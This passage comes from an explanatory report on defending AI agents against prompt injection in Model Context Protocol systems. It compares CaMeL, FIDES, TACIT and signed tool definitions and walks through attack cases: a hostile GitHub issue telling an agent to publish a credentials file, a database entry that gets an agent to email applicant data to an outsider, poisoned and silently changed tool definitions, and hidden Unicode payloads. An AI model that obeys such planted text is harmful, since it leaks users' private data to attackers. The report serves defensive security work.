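| Ordinary agent, no policy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
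| Ordinary agent with policy | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with policy | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policy stopped the attacks even without FIDES's hidden variables, but the variables let the agent complete more ordinary tasks. The average completion rate across the four environments fell from 84% to 42% when the ordinary agent had to obey the policy, and FIDES raised it to 50%. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

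The zero depends partly on how Costa and colleagues labeled data and counted attacks. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so their labels covered every place where the benchmark could put hostile text. A real company has to guess where such text might appear. They also excluded cases that AgentDojo had counted as successful but that the policy had blocked or deliberately permitted, such as harmless Slack messages. No attack in the benchmark broke the policy, but hostile text may still have affected some answers.

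*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. Nikolaou and colleagues later found that it substantially reduced task performance with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In a run without attacks, CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks. Of the rest, 22 failed because the planning model's program didn't do what the user wanted, and most of the others failed because the policy blocked them.

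Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks on each model, first without CaMeL and then with CaMeL on every agent:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
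| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Against these attacks, CaMeL had little left to prevent on the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result of zero successful attacks may reflect the benchmark's choice of attacks and doesn't make the model immune to attackers who adapt. The main reason to use CaMeL with a strong model is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising new attacks.

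The drop in completed tasks also shrinks as models improve. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the same five models, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the planning model had to write its program before it could see the data. Unlike an ordinary agent, a CaMeL agent can try another tool after an unexpected result only if its program already allows for it.

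### When one agent instructs another

In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, the few attacks that still worked against CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. Suppose the support company split its assistant into a coordinating agent and a mail agent, each protected by CaMeL. The coordinator would treat the ticket as untrusted, but it might copy the ticket's text into a request to the mail agent. The mail agent would treat that request as its user's instruction, so the attacker's words would reach its planning model as trusted input.

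Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents running on GPT-5.2. The user asked them to summarize some job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. A hostile entry in the database caused the last agent to email the summary to an outsider as well, although each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. They then proved that whenever agents can freely pass on what they have read, some user request will let untrusted data shape another agent's plan.

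Their solution sends instructions and data through separate channels. The coordinator would tell the mail agent to "send the provided text to the provided recipient" and pass both values as variables that the mail agent's planning model can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. With this change, no attack succeeded on any of the five models, and the success rate on the maintenance tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

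The problem matters for MCP because a server can itself be an agent. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which agents offer their abilities to one another as MCP servers. A host protected by CaMeL could then pass untrusted text to an agent without that protection.

### Successors and deployments in 2026

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. In its example, an agent sorts GitHub issues, and a hostile issue contains instructions to read a credentials file and post the contents as a public comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file but marks its contents as private, then blocks the comment because the commenting tool may publish only public data.

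CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues propose, checks a CaMeL program before any tool runs. CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a long job may fail at its last step. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring an agent to obtain approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. It could fully reproduce 22 of the 28 CaMeL security policies that the researchers tried to copy. Some of the others depended on facts available only while the program runs, such as who can read a shared file.

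In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a programming language's type system instead of a special interpreter. Their system, TACIT, is itself an MCP server. The agent sends it programs written in Scala, and the compiler rejects any that could send classified data to a forbidden place.

When TACIT protected the files, no secret appeared in the agent's output in 131 trials with each of two models. Without that protection, secrets leaked in two trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11 with MiniMax M2.5. Writing Scala instead of making ordinary tool calls did not make the agents noticeably worse. Three models did slightly better on simulated customer service, and the one model tested on coding did slightly worse. TACIT can't control an outside program once the agent has started it, so Odersky and colleagues recommend using a sandbox too.

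### What the guarantees assume

CaMeL and FIDES give firm guarantees only if the labels and the policy are correct. Microsoft's framework treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. If that happened to `read_ticket`, every hostile ticket would enter the conversation as trusted text. A policy that allowed any recipient would let FIDES approve an email to an attacker.

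The planning model and everything it reads must also be trustworthy, including the tool descriptions, which Costa and colleagues explicitly assume to be trusted. A poisoned definition of `read_ticket` would directly reach the planning model, which might write the attacker's instructions into its plan. Data-flow rules therefore don't replace metadata scans or pinning, because they depend on someone having checked the tool descriptions.

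CaMeL relies on servers to do what their tool descriptions say because, like a proxy, it can't stop a package such as postmark-mcp from altering an email after an approved call. Peters-Gill and colleagues also report that other researchers found a flaw in CaMeL's interpreter that lets a variable keep its trusted label even when an untrusted condition determined its value.

Even if all these conditions hold, false data can change an answer without changing any data flow. A policy that trusts the customer database would still accept an altered email address from it. The text of a message can also be misleading. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary, so the right person still receives a message through the right tool, but the information is missing.

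FIDES blocks direct flows of private data, but an observer could still infer some of it. Suppose the assistant emailed a courier only when a customer's record showed an unpaid bill. The courier could then learn about the bill just by receiving an email, even if its text revealed nothing.

### The work of writing and enforcing policies

Someone has to decide where the arguments of each important tool may come from. The support assistant needs only the three rules in the table above, but a company with hundreds of tools would need many more. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one comparison partly because CaMeL needs policies written for each benchmark. The same paper describes Progent, which generates a policy from each user request. That saves work, but the company then depends on a model to write the rules correctly.

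CaMeL also needs the format of each tool's result in advance, because the planning model writes code to handle results it has never seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these formats to the tool descriptions in both of their benchmarks. Output schemas are optional in MCP, and the `read_ticket` definition shown earlier has none. The support company would have to write the missing schemas or persuade the vendor to.

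When a policy blocks a legitimate action, the agent can ask a person to approve it. Gaire and colleagues describe human approval as the main defence in MCP systems and often the only one, but Costa and colleagues warn that these prompts can cause fatigue. A more precise policy can greatly reduce the number of requests. If the assistant handles 200 tickets a day and needs approval for any email it sends after reading untrusted text, employees will face about 200 requests a day. If it needs approval only when the recipient is not the verified sender, and one customer in 20 wants the reply sent elsewhere, they will face about ten.

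*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes another way to reduce these requests. Its system, PRUDENTIA, gives the planning model the policies so that it can avoid calls that would break them. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data once, instead of approving each later call that depends on it. The paper still favors approving each call that releases private information, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation. Endorsement saves time, but an employee who endorsed a ticket after reading only its first paragraph would also vouch for the attacker's instructions at the end.

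## Which gaps can changes to the protocol close?

CaMeL and FIDES need to know where each piece of data came from, but an MCP tool result doesn't have to say. Several other gaps also exist because the protocol leaves something out. A tool definition has no signature, the official registry stores no definitions, and a client may accept a changed definition without asking anyone. Five additions could help:

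| Addition | What it would make visible | Who would have to act | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed and versioned definitions | Who published a definition, and any change by someone else | Server and client developers | Not in the specification |
| Compulsory new approval | Any change to an approved definition | Client and host developers | Not in the specification |
| Exact approval screens | Text that the model receives but the user doesn't see | Host developers | Not in the specification |
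| Registry record of definitions | When a definition changed, and whether all customers receive the same one | Registries and publishers | No field for definitions in August |
| Origin labels on results | Which parts of a result an outsider wrote | Server and host developers | Not in the specification |

The July revision includes none of the five changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They were also not among the 36 proposals that the maintainers had accepted or made final by mid-May, according to Model Context Protocol's official index, *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*. The next revision is due on 30 March 2027, and proposals normally have to be final two and a half months before a release, which would be mid-January. A proposal that misses that deadline has to wait for a later release, and the one after March is due in September.

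### Signed and versioned definitions

In June 2025, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, proposed an Enhanced Tool Definition Interface that adds signatures and version numbers to tool definitions. For `read_ticket` it would work like this:

1. The helpdesk vendor creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to clients, for example through a registry of trusted keys.
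2. The vendor writes a full definition of `read_ticket`, including its schemas, a version number and the permissions it needs, and signs it with the private key.
3. The client checks the signature with the public key before it shows the tool to the employee or the model. It can hide or block a tool if the signature is missing or wrong.
4. The employee approves the tool and its permissions. The client stores the version number and a hash of the definition.
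5. Whenever the client receives the definition again, it repeats the signature check and compares the version and hash with the stored ones. It asks for new approval if the version is newer, or if the text has changed under the same version number.

The last two steps are a form of pinning. The signature also proves who published the definition, so a stranger can no longer copy the vendor's tool and pass it off as genuine. Bhatt and colleagues call this impersonation "tool poisoning", while Invariant Labs uses the term for hostile instructions in a definition, whoever wrote them. If the vendor itself put hostile instructions in `read_ticket`, its signature would still be valid.

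The protection also depends on the client having the right public key. An attacker can create a key pair as easily as the vendor can, so someone has to decide which publishers to trust. An attacker who steals the vendor's private key can sign anything in the vendor's name.

ETDI is also meant to detect changes to the backend behind a tool's definition. The signed text can include a hash of the backend's API contract, which formally describes the requests the backend accepts and the answers it returns. If the contract changes, the tool then needs a new version and new approval. But a publisher can change what the code does without changing the contract.

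In Bhatt and colleagues' example of a rug pull, a wallpaper tool approved as version 1.0 later starts to search the user's documents and upload financial files. If its publisher kept the same definition, contract and version number, the changed tool would pass every check above. ETDI's rules require a new version for any change in what a tool does, but a dishonest publisher can ignore them.

A signature proves who wrote a tool's definition and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the tool is harmless or that its data is true. The publisher of postmark-mcp could have signed the definition of its email tool, and the signature would have stayed valid when the code began to copy emails. An honest vendor's signed `read_ticket` tool would still return a hostile ticket. Signatures do make it easier to hold publishers accountable, because after an attack, users can refuse everything signed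 with the same key.

#### Related proposals

A proposal, SEP-1766, would require servers to publish a SHA-256 hash of every tool. It was still open on 1 May, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design record from a project that was already implementing it. A client can itself hash the definitions it receives, and a server that sent two customers different definitions could send each a matching hash. Published hashes would therefore be useful mainly if someone else recorded them.

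In *MCPS*, Sharif (2026) proposes signing every message as well as every tool definition. A signature would show that nobody had altered a result on its way from the server, but the server could still have relayed a hostile ticket. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), so it is outside MCP's own process. The March version had no IETF area director responsible for it, and the August version expires in February 2027.

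Another open proposal, SEP-1763, would standardise interceptors, which are programs that check, change or record MCP messages as they pass. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, reports that the proposal dates from November 2025 and is still a draft, although it now has its own working group. A common standard could make inspection tools easier to install, but interceptors would not reveal any message that a proxy can't already read.

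### New approval and exact approval screens

A server can notify clients that its tool list has changed, but the notification only tells them to fetch the new list. In *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, Rashidi (2026) points out that MCP doesn't require new approval after a change or require clients to show users the same text that the model receives.

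If clients had been required to get new approval for changes, they would have withheld productivity-suite's changed metadata until the user accepted it. The Trail of Bits wrapper already does this for servers behind it, and a rule in the specification would extend the protection to people who don't know about the wrapper.

Like pinning, the rule would have to cover the whole definition and would still miss changes to code. Frequent requests would also lead people to approve changes without reading them.

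An approval screen that showed the exact text sent to the model would address a weakness exploited by Invariant Labs' first attack on Cursor, where the user saw a simpler description than the model did. The screen would have to make every character visible and show long values in full. But few people would read it all. A server with 40 tools and 150 words in each definition would give the user 6,000 words to read, which would take about 25 minutes. The exact text would be most useful after a definition changed, when the screen could highlight a single new sentence about `send_email`.

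A rule about approval screens would probably be harder to enforce than one about messages. A proposal for the core Model Context Protocol standard now needs a test in the protocol's conformance suite before it can become final, and the official programming libraries are scored with the same suite. The suite can test how a library handles a message, but the host's developer designs the approval screen separately.

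### Registries that record definitions

If the official registry stored every tool definition, or at least its hash, with a publication date, the support company could compare the `read_ticket` definition its client received with the public one. It could then detect a poisoned version that the vendor sent only to its account.

The vendor could put the poisoned text in the registry too, but then any researcher could read it. If the vendor had also signed the definition it sent to the support company, the company would have evidence of the attack that would be hard for the vendor to deny.

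The record would also show how often definitions change, which the existing registry studies couldn't measure. But honest vendors would sometimes forget to update it, and each lapse would look like an attack. Vendors that offer different tools to different accounts would have to record every version.

### Labels for the origin of data

An honest helpdesk vendor knows which parts of a ticket the customer wrote and which parts its own system filled in. A labelled result might look like this (MCP has no standard format, so the field names are invented):

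```json
{
  "sender": {
    "value": "customer@example.com",
    "origin": "verified_login"
  },
  "text": {
    "value": "My invoice is wrong...",
    "origin": "external_user"
  }
}
```

CaMeL or FIDES could use these labels to distinguish the verified sender from the ticket's text. Without them, the support company has to work out where each field came from and write the labels itself.

Labels are only as reliable as the server that supplies them. A malicious server could label its own instructions as verified, and an honest one could give a trusted label to a customer record that an attacker had altered. A client could limit the damage by trusting no part of a result more than it trusts the server, and using labels only to lower that trust. The support company could then trust the vendor's sender field but not the ticket text, and trust nothing from an unknown server.

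### The revision of 28 July 2026

The Model Context Protocol project describes the July revision as the largest since the protocol's launch. The revision was mainly meant to make remote servers easier to run at scale, but several of its changes also affect how easily someone can inspect a server.

#### No handshake or session

A client can now request a tool list without first opening a session. It can also send a new request, `server/discover`, to learn a server's supported versions, capabilities and identity. Model Context Protocol's proposal for the change requires every server to support this request. Both changes make a scanner slightly simpler to build.

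Without sessions, it is harder to follow a task from one message to the next. The machine-learning company Hugging Face first ran its MCP server without sessions and could not track which clients were making which calls, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project. It then started using session IDs to do this.

The revision offers a partial replacement by standardising the names of the fields that carry trace identifiers. If the host, gateway and server all use these fields, an investigator can combine their logs into one record of a task. A malicious server can leave its actions out of that record, but the host and gateway would still have their own logs.

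Removing sessions from the protocol is likely to affect few servers. Alexander reports a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source repositories in which 90% did not use session IDs in their own code. Only 0.7% used them to route traffic through a proxy or gateway, but proxies and gateways may also inspect the traffic they route.

Remote requests must now also name the method and, where relevant, the tool in their HTTP headers, and servers must reject a request if its headers and body don't match. A gateway can therefore block every call to a particular tool without reading the body, but it still has to read the body to check the recipient of an email.

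#### Client details on every request

Including client details in each request helps a gateway record which program made the call, but it also helps a malicious server recognise a scanner. The Model Context Protocol proposal required the client's name, while the final specification only recommends it, so a program can omit its name if its owner doesn't want it identified in the logs.

Honest servers increasingly vary their tool lists according to the capabilities a client declares. In November, the Model Context Protocol project published a draft extension for sending files. Under the draft, if a client's list request doesn't declare support for the extension, the server should leave out any tool that takes files or offer an alternative. A scanner that declares no capabilities would miss such a tool even on an honest server, so scanners should declare the same capabilities as the host they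 are meant to protect.

#### Lifetimes and sharing scope for tool lists

A server must now state how many milliseconds its tool list stays fresh and whether different users may share a stored copy. For example, the helpdesk server might return these two fields with its list:

```json
{
  "ttlMs": 3600000,
  "cacheScope": "public"
}
```

A client could then reuse the list for an hour. This generally helps inspection, because a server has fewer opportunities to substitute a different definition. Alexander explains that under the old rules, a host that split its work among several subagents had to request every server's list for each subagent. With ten subagents and two servers, the host had to make 20 requests, compared with two if the subagents can share the lists.

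A company gateway could fetch a public tool list once, inspect it and give all 50 employees the same copy. The vendor could still send the company a poisoned list, but it couldn't single out one employee. The vendor could avoid this control by marking the list private or giving it a very short lifetime.

The stated lifetime is only a hint about the list and doesn't cover the tools' code, so a company shouldn't assume a scan result stays valid for the hour.

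#### Interface templates declared in advance

An extension called MCP Apps lets a server supply a web page that the host displays in a sandboxed frame. The helpdesk server could use it to show an employee a list of open tickets with buttons. Tools declare their page templates so that the host can fetch and review them before anything runs. Actions taken on the page go through the same consent and audit steps as ordinary tool calls.

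Early declaration helps because a scanner can read the template along with the tool definitions, but the data that fills the template arrives later. Kale warns that an attacker could use an MCP tool to store a malicious script that runs when someone else views the page. If the helpdesk template inserted ticket text without making it safe for display, a customer could put a script in a ticket, though the sandbox would limit the damage. A reviewer might notice the unsafe template but would find no script in it.

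### State handles

Removing sessions raised the question of who protects a server's stored state. Suppose the helpdesk server lets the assistant open a case and add notes to it. Previously, the server could associate the open case with the session. Now the tool that opens the case returns an identifier called a state handle, such as `case_7f3a`, and the model passes it back with each later call.

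Handles make inspection easier because they appear in ordinary arguments and results. An article from the Agentic AI Foundation argues that this lets auditors see state that was previously hidden in the connection. A proxy can record which case each call changed.

Kale worries about the same visibility and argues that the revision moves security duties from the protocol to server and application developers. A handle is text in a conversation, so a hostile ticket could plant one or trick the assistant into revealing one. Kale calls such a handle a valid credential and wants servers to check it on every request. The Agentic AI Foundation likewise tells developers to decide when handles expire, who owns them and how to clean them up.

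In a proposal written months before Kale's article, Alexander accepts that handles will turn up in chat logs and in instructions to subagents, but argues that session IDs had the same weakness. MCP's Python library, for example, could accept a session ID without checking that it belonged to the account making the request, so anyone with an account and a leaked session ID could take over the session.

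Alexander advises servers to check both the handle and the account on every call, so that a stolen handle is useless from another account. A server without logins should use long random handles that expire. But Alexander says this is guidance, not a requirement, because the protocol doesn't distinguish a handle from any other text. Kale is therefore right that the work falls to developers, although a handle is a credential only on servers that don't check the account or have no accounts.

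Even a careful check of the account would not fully protect the support assistant, because the company uses one helpdesk account for all its customers' cases. If a hostile ticket contained the handle of another customer's case, the assistant would send that handle from the right account and the server would accept it. A long random handle would be hard to guess, but it might have leaked. A data-flow rule could block the call because the handle came from the ticket's text.

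### Who could act

In April, Rostamzadeh and colleagues listed 49 attacks and assigned each to the part of the system that could prevent it earliest, with another part as a fallback. They assigned rug pulls to the registry, with the host as the fallback. The registry can check only what the publisher submits, but the host is running when the tool starts to misbehave.

They then judged which attacks each of 13 defences could cover. The table shows the defence with the highest coverage in each part of the system:

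| Part of the system | Highest coverage by one defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and supply chain | 100% | ToolHive |
| Server | 50% | MCP Guardian, ToolHive |
| Network connection | 50% | MCP-Gateway |
| Model | 44% | MCIP-Guardian, MCP-Guard |
| Host | 38% | MCP-Gateway |
| Client | 36% | MCP Guardian, MCP-Defender, AIM-MCP |

These figures show what a defence is designed to address, but they don't measure how often it works. MCP-Scan, for example, scores 83% for the registry and supply chain, a group that includes tool poisoning, but it missed most of the servers with poisoned tool definitions in Zhao and colleagues' test.

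High scores are also rare in the registry row. Ten of the 13 defences cover 17% or less of that group, which helps explain why Rostamzadeh and colleagues still consider it underprotected. Their paper is inconsistent about the network connection. According to the text, only MCP-Gateway provides any coverage there, but the table lists two other defences at 25% each.

Recommended changes include stronger checks in the host, safer network connections, and better control over where servers come from and how they are updated. Signatures and registry records would help with the last of these, but publishers, registries and client developers would need to agree on a format.

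The US National Security Agency published guidance on MCP in May. According to Kale, the agency warned that adoption had outpaced the protocol's security model. Kale also cites a scan in which the internet-monitoring company Censys found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet in late April.

The July revision now requires clients to check a login service's identity when the service supplies it, which makes it harder for a malicious service to obtain a login code meant for another service. But logins remain optional, as Park (2026) explained in *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers* shortly before the release.

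Host developers can improve approvals without waiting for the next protocol revision. Their hosts already receive every tool definition and control the approval screen, so they could show users the exact text and ask for approval again whenever it changes.
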